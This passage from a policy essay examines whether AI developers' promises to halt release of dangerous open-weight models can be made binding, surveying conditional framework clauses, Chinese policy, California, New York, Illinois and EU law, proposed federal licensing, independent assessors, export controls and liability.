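Developers know that stopping alone may achieve little, and some of their policies account for this. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

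Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is looser because it says the company's adoption of its protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Anthropic had a similar exception before it dropped its pause commitment.

One argument for such clauses is that they are honest. Few people would expect a company to keep its strictest rules for years while a careless competitor took its customers, and a company that says in advance that it would relax them misleads nobody. A conditional promise can also encourage restraint. If each developer will hold back only while the others do, each knows that publishing would release the others from their promises. Schelling's two donors were in a similar position, each giving another instalment because the other had.

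But the condition is most likely to be met when stopping matters most. Dangerous capabilities spread among developers within months, and because of the curse, one of them will probably be careless or mistaken. Suppose each of the ten developers above promises to withhold its model unless a rival publishes an equivalent. If one misjudges the danger and publishes, the other nine can publish too without breaking their promises.

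GLM-5.3 may already be such a case. Fasano and colleagues describe it as a strong hacking model without meaningful safeguards, though OpenAI would have to decide whether it counts as High. OpenAI still restricted Astra's strongest hacking functions when it released that model days after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, so a company with this option will not necessarily use it.

OpenAI's conditions still constrain it somewhat when it hosts a model, because its safeguards must be more protective than its rival's. They would constrain it much less if it released open weights. If the rival's model has no safeguards, a little refusal training counts as more protective, even though downloaders can remove it in an afternoon. The clause also applies whether the rival's model is hosted or downloadable, which is the same weakness as in DeepSeek's tiers.

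On the whole, these clauses make a promise more honest but considerably weaker. A narrower clause would preserve more of the promise's value. It could apply only when someone outside the company confirms that an equally dangerous model is already free to download. It would also need a fixed upper limit, to stop the risk from rising step by step.

### What Beijing allows

At the end of 2026, expecting somebody else to publish largely means expecting Chinese companies to do so, since Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek have produced most of the leading open models. Whether they continue depends partly on the Chinese government, which Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks has not yet decided how to balance openness and control.

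At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". His next point was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and he ended the speech by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster notes that Chinese leaders have paired development with security in this way for years. Some observers took the call for openness as a promise of open weights whatever the risk, but that reading leaves out what Xi said about security.

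The Chinese government has good reasons to like open models. They put Chinese technology into products around the world and challenge the high prices of American companies. They also suit developers that are short of chips, because downloaders run the models on their own hardware. In its 2025 plan for global AI governance, the government called for cross-border open-source communities.

China's controls apply mainly to services. Under rules from 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must meet content, data and privacy requirements, and services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment. These rules give the government no way to recall weights downloaded abroad. The government could stop a company from publishing weights, and Webster infers from its inaction that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

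Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, since the state already monitors the platforms anyone would need to reach a large audience. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change them. He wrote that in August. By October, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware, and that proposal may have influenced Moonshot.

An American developer therefore can't be sure that a Chinese rival will publish the next model. If Beijing decided that models capable of hacking were too dangerous to export, the gap between open and closed models could widen within months, and a stop by the remaining open-weight developers would achieve much more than it would today. Anyone who had kept a copy of GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro could still use it.

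## What could make a promise to stop binding?

A company that writes its own stopping rule can usually rewrite it, judge whether a model has triggered it and choose its own punishment for a breach. The promise binds only if somebody else holds at least one of those powers. By December 2026, three American states and the European Union had passed laws taking some of these powers away from companies, two leading developers had given outside assessors access, and members of Congress had proposed going much further. None of these measures can retrieve a file people have already downloaded, so controlling open weights depends almost entirely on acting before release.

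### Fines for breaking your own rules

Most frontier safety frameworks include no penalty for breaking them. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) adds one for companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. These companies must publish a framework and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can sue those that don't for up to $1 million per violation. That is a small penalty for them, since even the smallest company covered takes in about $1.4 million a day.

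The company still writes the framework, including the thresholds, and the law doesn't require it to halt when it reaches one. The law may even make firm promises less attractive, because the attorney general can't sue a company over a promise it never made. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, so a developer that sincerely promises to stop and later changes its mind would probably be within the law.

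A developer can also lawfully amend its framework just before a threshold binds. California's law gives it 30 days after a "material modification" to publish the new version and a justification, so it could weaken the rule on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and publish both on 31 March. OpenAI took 27 days to go from its first warning about Astra to the release, less than the 30 days allowed. The law doesn't specify whether the old version binds the company until the new one is public, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that it doesn't define "material modification" either.

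The law doesn't exempt open weights. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, which plainly includes publishing the weights. But it doesn't require the developer to test what the model can do once somebody has removed its refusals.

One legal definition of catastrophic risk lets a developer disregard information that people can already get elsewhere, but only from "a source other than a foundation model". If a rival has published a model that explains how to make a nerve agent, the developer can't use that release as a reason to disregard the same explanation from its own model. Meta adopted a similar baseline in 2026. This kind of baseline prevents the step-by-step rise in risk that can occur when developers compare each new model with those already released.

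The law also makes breaches easier to discover. Staff who work on critical safety risks can report a breach to the attorney general, and the company may not punish them for it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

### New York's retreat and Illinois's auditors

New York first passed something closer to a stopping rule. The AI law database AGORA's entry *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* records that the version enacted in December 2025 prohibited deployments that posed a risk of critical harm. The governor had already negotiated changes with lawmakers, and signed them in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The changes replaced the whole article before it took effect.

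The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no such prohibition. Its 30-day clause and definition of "deploy" are the same as those in California's law. A large developer needs a current disclosure statement on file to operate in the state, but the statement covers matters such as its owners and contact details, and officials can't reject a model for being dangerous. Legislators, too, can evidently weaken a rule before it binds. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum fines to a tenth of what they had been, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

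Illinois's main contribution is a way to check whether developers follow their own frameworks. Akerman, a law firm, points out that California and New York have no clear way yet to do this. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and its payment can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports any material departures from the law's requirements, including the duty to follow the framework. The company then has 30 days to publish the report with redactions. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a version of SB 53 with annual audits from 2030, but legislators dropped them from the final text.

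The Illinois auditor checks whether a company followed its own written policy, and can't block a release. A yearly audit can also come too late for open weights. If a company breaks its policy by releasing a model in February and the auditor reports in December, people will have had the weights for ten months.

### Europe's duty to reduce risk

The EU's AI Act deals better with late amendments because a company that weakens its framework just before a launch still has a legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. This duty applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure.

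The accompanying Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. When signatories update their framework, they record what changed and why, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five working days. As Özcan and colleagues explain, the Code recommends the same core precautions for open and closed models. Because developers can't monitor downloaded copies of open models, it puts more weight on safeguards before release and on clear documentation. Mistral, a French company known for open-weight models, reportedly committed to the Code, while Meta declined to sign in 2025.

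The EU AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation requirements, unless they pose systemic risk. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall could work within hours on a hosted model, but it would achieve very little once the weights were public.

| Law | In force | Can a developer weaken its framework just before release? | Open weights | Largest fine |
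|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Yes, with a public justification within 30 days | Covered, with no special rule | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Yes, on the same terms | Covered, with no special rule | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Yes, on the same terms | Covered, with no special rule | $1 million, then $3 million |
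| EU, AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Yes, but the Act's own duties remain | No exemption if the model poses systemic risk | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU could fine a company with €20 billion in revenue €600 million, which might change the company's decision. But outsiders may find it hard to see whether the threat of a fine works. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California makes developers report publicly, while the EU has them report to regulators.

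The American laws could also stop applying. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and an executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the California and New York laws could be prime targets.

### Permission to publish

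A government that can block a release takes over the decision and the action, the two parts of the rule that a company is most tempted to bend. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would create this power. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | How the government could stop one |
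|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent organisations | Block a dangerous model, though without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Block a model that fails government standards, or order an emergency halt |

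For open weights, the difference matters most when the government is slow. MONITOR keeps the model private until somebody approves it, whereas a power to block lets the developer publish unless somebody intervenes in time. Suppose that a regulator needs ten weeks to evaluate a model and the developer is ready to publish in four. A licensing system would delay publication by six weeks, while a blocking order in week ten would come six weeks after the weights were published. The regulator might issue a temporary order in week three, but it would have to do so before finishing its evaluation.

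Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act to be the strongest of the three. It would also let officials limit how quickly a company's models gain capabilities. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, they would start in July 2028, over a year after somebody could plausibly publish weights with Astra's hacking ability. The emergency orders would be available almost at once, so much would depend on how officials used them. The Commerce Secretary also could not stop a company in Beijing from publishing its weights.

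The government already has a looser version of this power. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) describes an arrangement that grew out of a June 2026 executive order. The administration has not published the framework, and it is unclear which models it covers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* calls the federal regime voluntary and says that the NSA's director will define the covered models. A secret rule may well stop a dangerous release, but outsiders can't count on it, just as Hellman couldn't obey the NSA when it wouldn't tell him what to avoid.

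Many campaigners want Congress to replace this with binding standards. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and dozens of other organisations and individuals told Senate leaders in a letter that the government, "not AI companies", should set these standards. They called for mandatory independent audits and warned against trading strong state laws for weak federal ones.

### Inspectors without a veto

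Two developers have voluntarily let outsiders take part in measurement. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. This is a clear improvement for METR over the gpt-oss review, when it needed OpenAI's approval to publish anything.

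These arrangements matter because a penalty deters only if people find out about the breach. If assessors raise the chance of discovery from 25 to 90 per cent, the expected penalty for breaking a promise becomes 3.6 times as large, whether the penalty is a fine or a lost reputation.

METR's staff have less power than the bank examiners Anthropic compared them to, who work inside banks for a government that can shut the bank. METR's assessors can write a report, but they can't stop the company from releasing a model they think is over a threshold, and they have access because the company chose to let them in.

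A critical report can still help after a hosted launch, because the company can restrict the model. With open weights, a report published a few weeks late could be worthless. A developer could fix this by promising to publish weights only after the assessors' report has been public for 30 days. Neither company has announced such a rule, though both need it less for their leading models, which they keep on their own servers.

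Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. A pre-launch audit can do more good than Illinois's annual check if the company has to wait for the findings before launching.

### Where export controls can act

Export controls let a government impose a stop that the developer never promised. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

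That was a remarkably effective stop, but it worked only because Anthropic had kept the weights.

Controls on open weights have to apply before publication. A government can require a licence before a company sends unpublished weights to a foreign customer or data centre. It can also restrict the chips needed to train or run large models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted published weights, and the Trump administration dropped it that May. US export law has long similarly exempted most technology and software that anyone can freely obtain.

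Oddly, under this exception, sending the weights to one engineer abroad might require a licence, while giving them to everybody might not. Ending the exception for dangerous weights would let officials act before publication, but once the weights were published, officials would face the same problem they had with PGP.

### What a developer could sign now

A developer can make its promise more believable without waiting for Congress. The methods below are proposals, although some companies have adopted parts of them.

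**An outside release decision.** The developer could give up sole control over release by signing a contract that lets it publish weights only with the written approval of an independent trust. A technical lock alone wouldn't work, because the company needs the weights to run its own service. The contract would therefore need a penalty, such as a large deposit that the company forfeits if it publishes without permission. The company must not be able to dismiss the trustees or pay them to waive the penalty, the weakness Schelling noticed in his house buyer's bet. Meta's plan to have independent directors approve its release criteria is a step in this direction, but Zuckerberg still controls the company.

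**Notice before weakening.** The developer could promise to give six months' notice before loosening its rule, while stricter changes would apply immediately. Models already in training when it gives notice would stay under the old rule. This would prevent the developer from amending the policy between a test and a launch, which is the easiest way to escape the promise. A legislature could achieve nearly the same by making companies publish a weaker framework 180 days before using it, instead of letting them publish it up to 30 days after. None of the three state laws requires advance notice. The notice would have to contain the exact new wording, because otherwise a company could meet the requirement by announcing every year that it might relax something.

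The developer could specify both the trigger and how it is measured by publishing the test, the score that means stop, and the budget the test assumes an attacker has. For an open-weight model, the score should come from a maliciously fine-tuned version. OpenAI's published figures for biology are a partial example, though they don't automatically trigger a halt.

Some companies may have good reasons to keep the details private. OpenAI told METR that it had pre-registered thresholds for biology and chemistry but didn't reveal them. It could have published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. If the company adds random text to the document first, nobody can practically work out the document from the hash, but changing even one digit of a threshold would produce a different hash. When the company later revealed the document, anybody could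 check that the thresholds hadn't changed, though this wouldn't show that they were sensible.

All three devices come too late for weights that are already public. They are also only as strong as the contract behind them, so a notice period that the company can delete without notice is no more binding than the rest of its policy.

### Who pays for the harm

Liability would make the developer bear more of the damage its release does to strangers. People can already sue companies for negligence, but winning would be difficult when the immediate culprit is a criminal on another continent. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care. Their draft would also have overridden state laws. The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models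 take against other people.

That last proposal is better suited to an AI agent that breaks into a hospital by mistake than to a downloader who does so on purpose. With open weights, a victim might also struggle to prove which model the attacker used, or how much somebody else had changed it. New York's law gives victims no right to sue under it, and explicitly lets a developer argue that another person was responsible.

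Even perfect courts can't collect more than a company has. Suppose that publishing a model would earn its developer $300 million, with a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the release is a bad idea. But if the company is worth $10 billion, it can lose at most a tenth of the damage in court. Its expected loss is then only $100 million, which is less than it would earn, so it publishes.

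Compulsory insurance could correct this. An insurer covering the full $100 billion would want at least $1 billion for the policy, so the company would rather keep the model private. The insurer would also have a strong reason to run its own tests on the model. However, it would need to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and companies might find that nobody would insure them at any price, which would amount to a ban on open weights.

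### Could binding rules make things worse?

A fixed line can be wrong. The state laws use 10²⁶ operations to decide which models they cover, but the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day be dangerous too. Starting by 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definition. This is reasonable because the line can then move on a schedule instead of during a company's launch. Broken tests need to be fixed faster. If a test's answers leaked, an outside body could immediately replace it with an equally hard one, but any easier threshold would take effect only after the notice period.

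The companies could also end up writing the rules that bind them. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it legally harder than it already was to stop a dangerous release. This risk is a serious objection to a single regulator whose approval overrides everyone else's. It is less serious if states can keep stricter laws, as they could under the three proposals from December, and the regulator has to publish its reasons. A captured regulator would still be a poor defence against an irreversible release, but leaving the decision with the company isn't obviously better, since the company would then control it directly.

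The free-speech problem is harder. A court accepted Bernstein's argument that source code is speech, but weights are long lists of numbers that nobody can read. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to go to court quickly and prove that a film was unprotected.

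In the case of AI, the government would have to prove the danger quickly, with tests that often can't settle the question. Private contracts may avoid part of this difficulty. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed a man to sue two newspapers that had named him after promising not to. A court might therefore enforce a developer's agreement to withhold weights even if publishing them would otherwise be protected speech.

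A legal power to stop publication also gives a few companies and the government more control over the strongest models. The June directive took two of Anthropic's products away from every customer, and a president could use the same kind of order against a company that had annoyed him. Tying the power to named tests, limiting each order to a few months and allowing a quick appeal would make such abuse harder. Those limits would do less to reduce the companies' control, because a lab barred from publishing its best model can usually keep using it, a situation Zuckerberg called the most dangerous of all.
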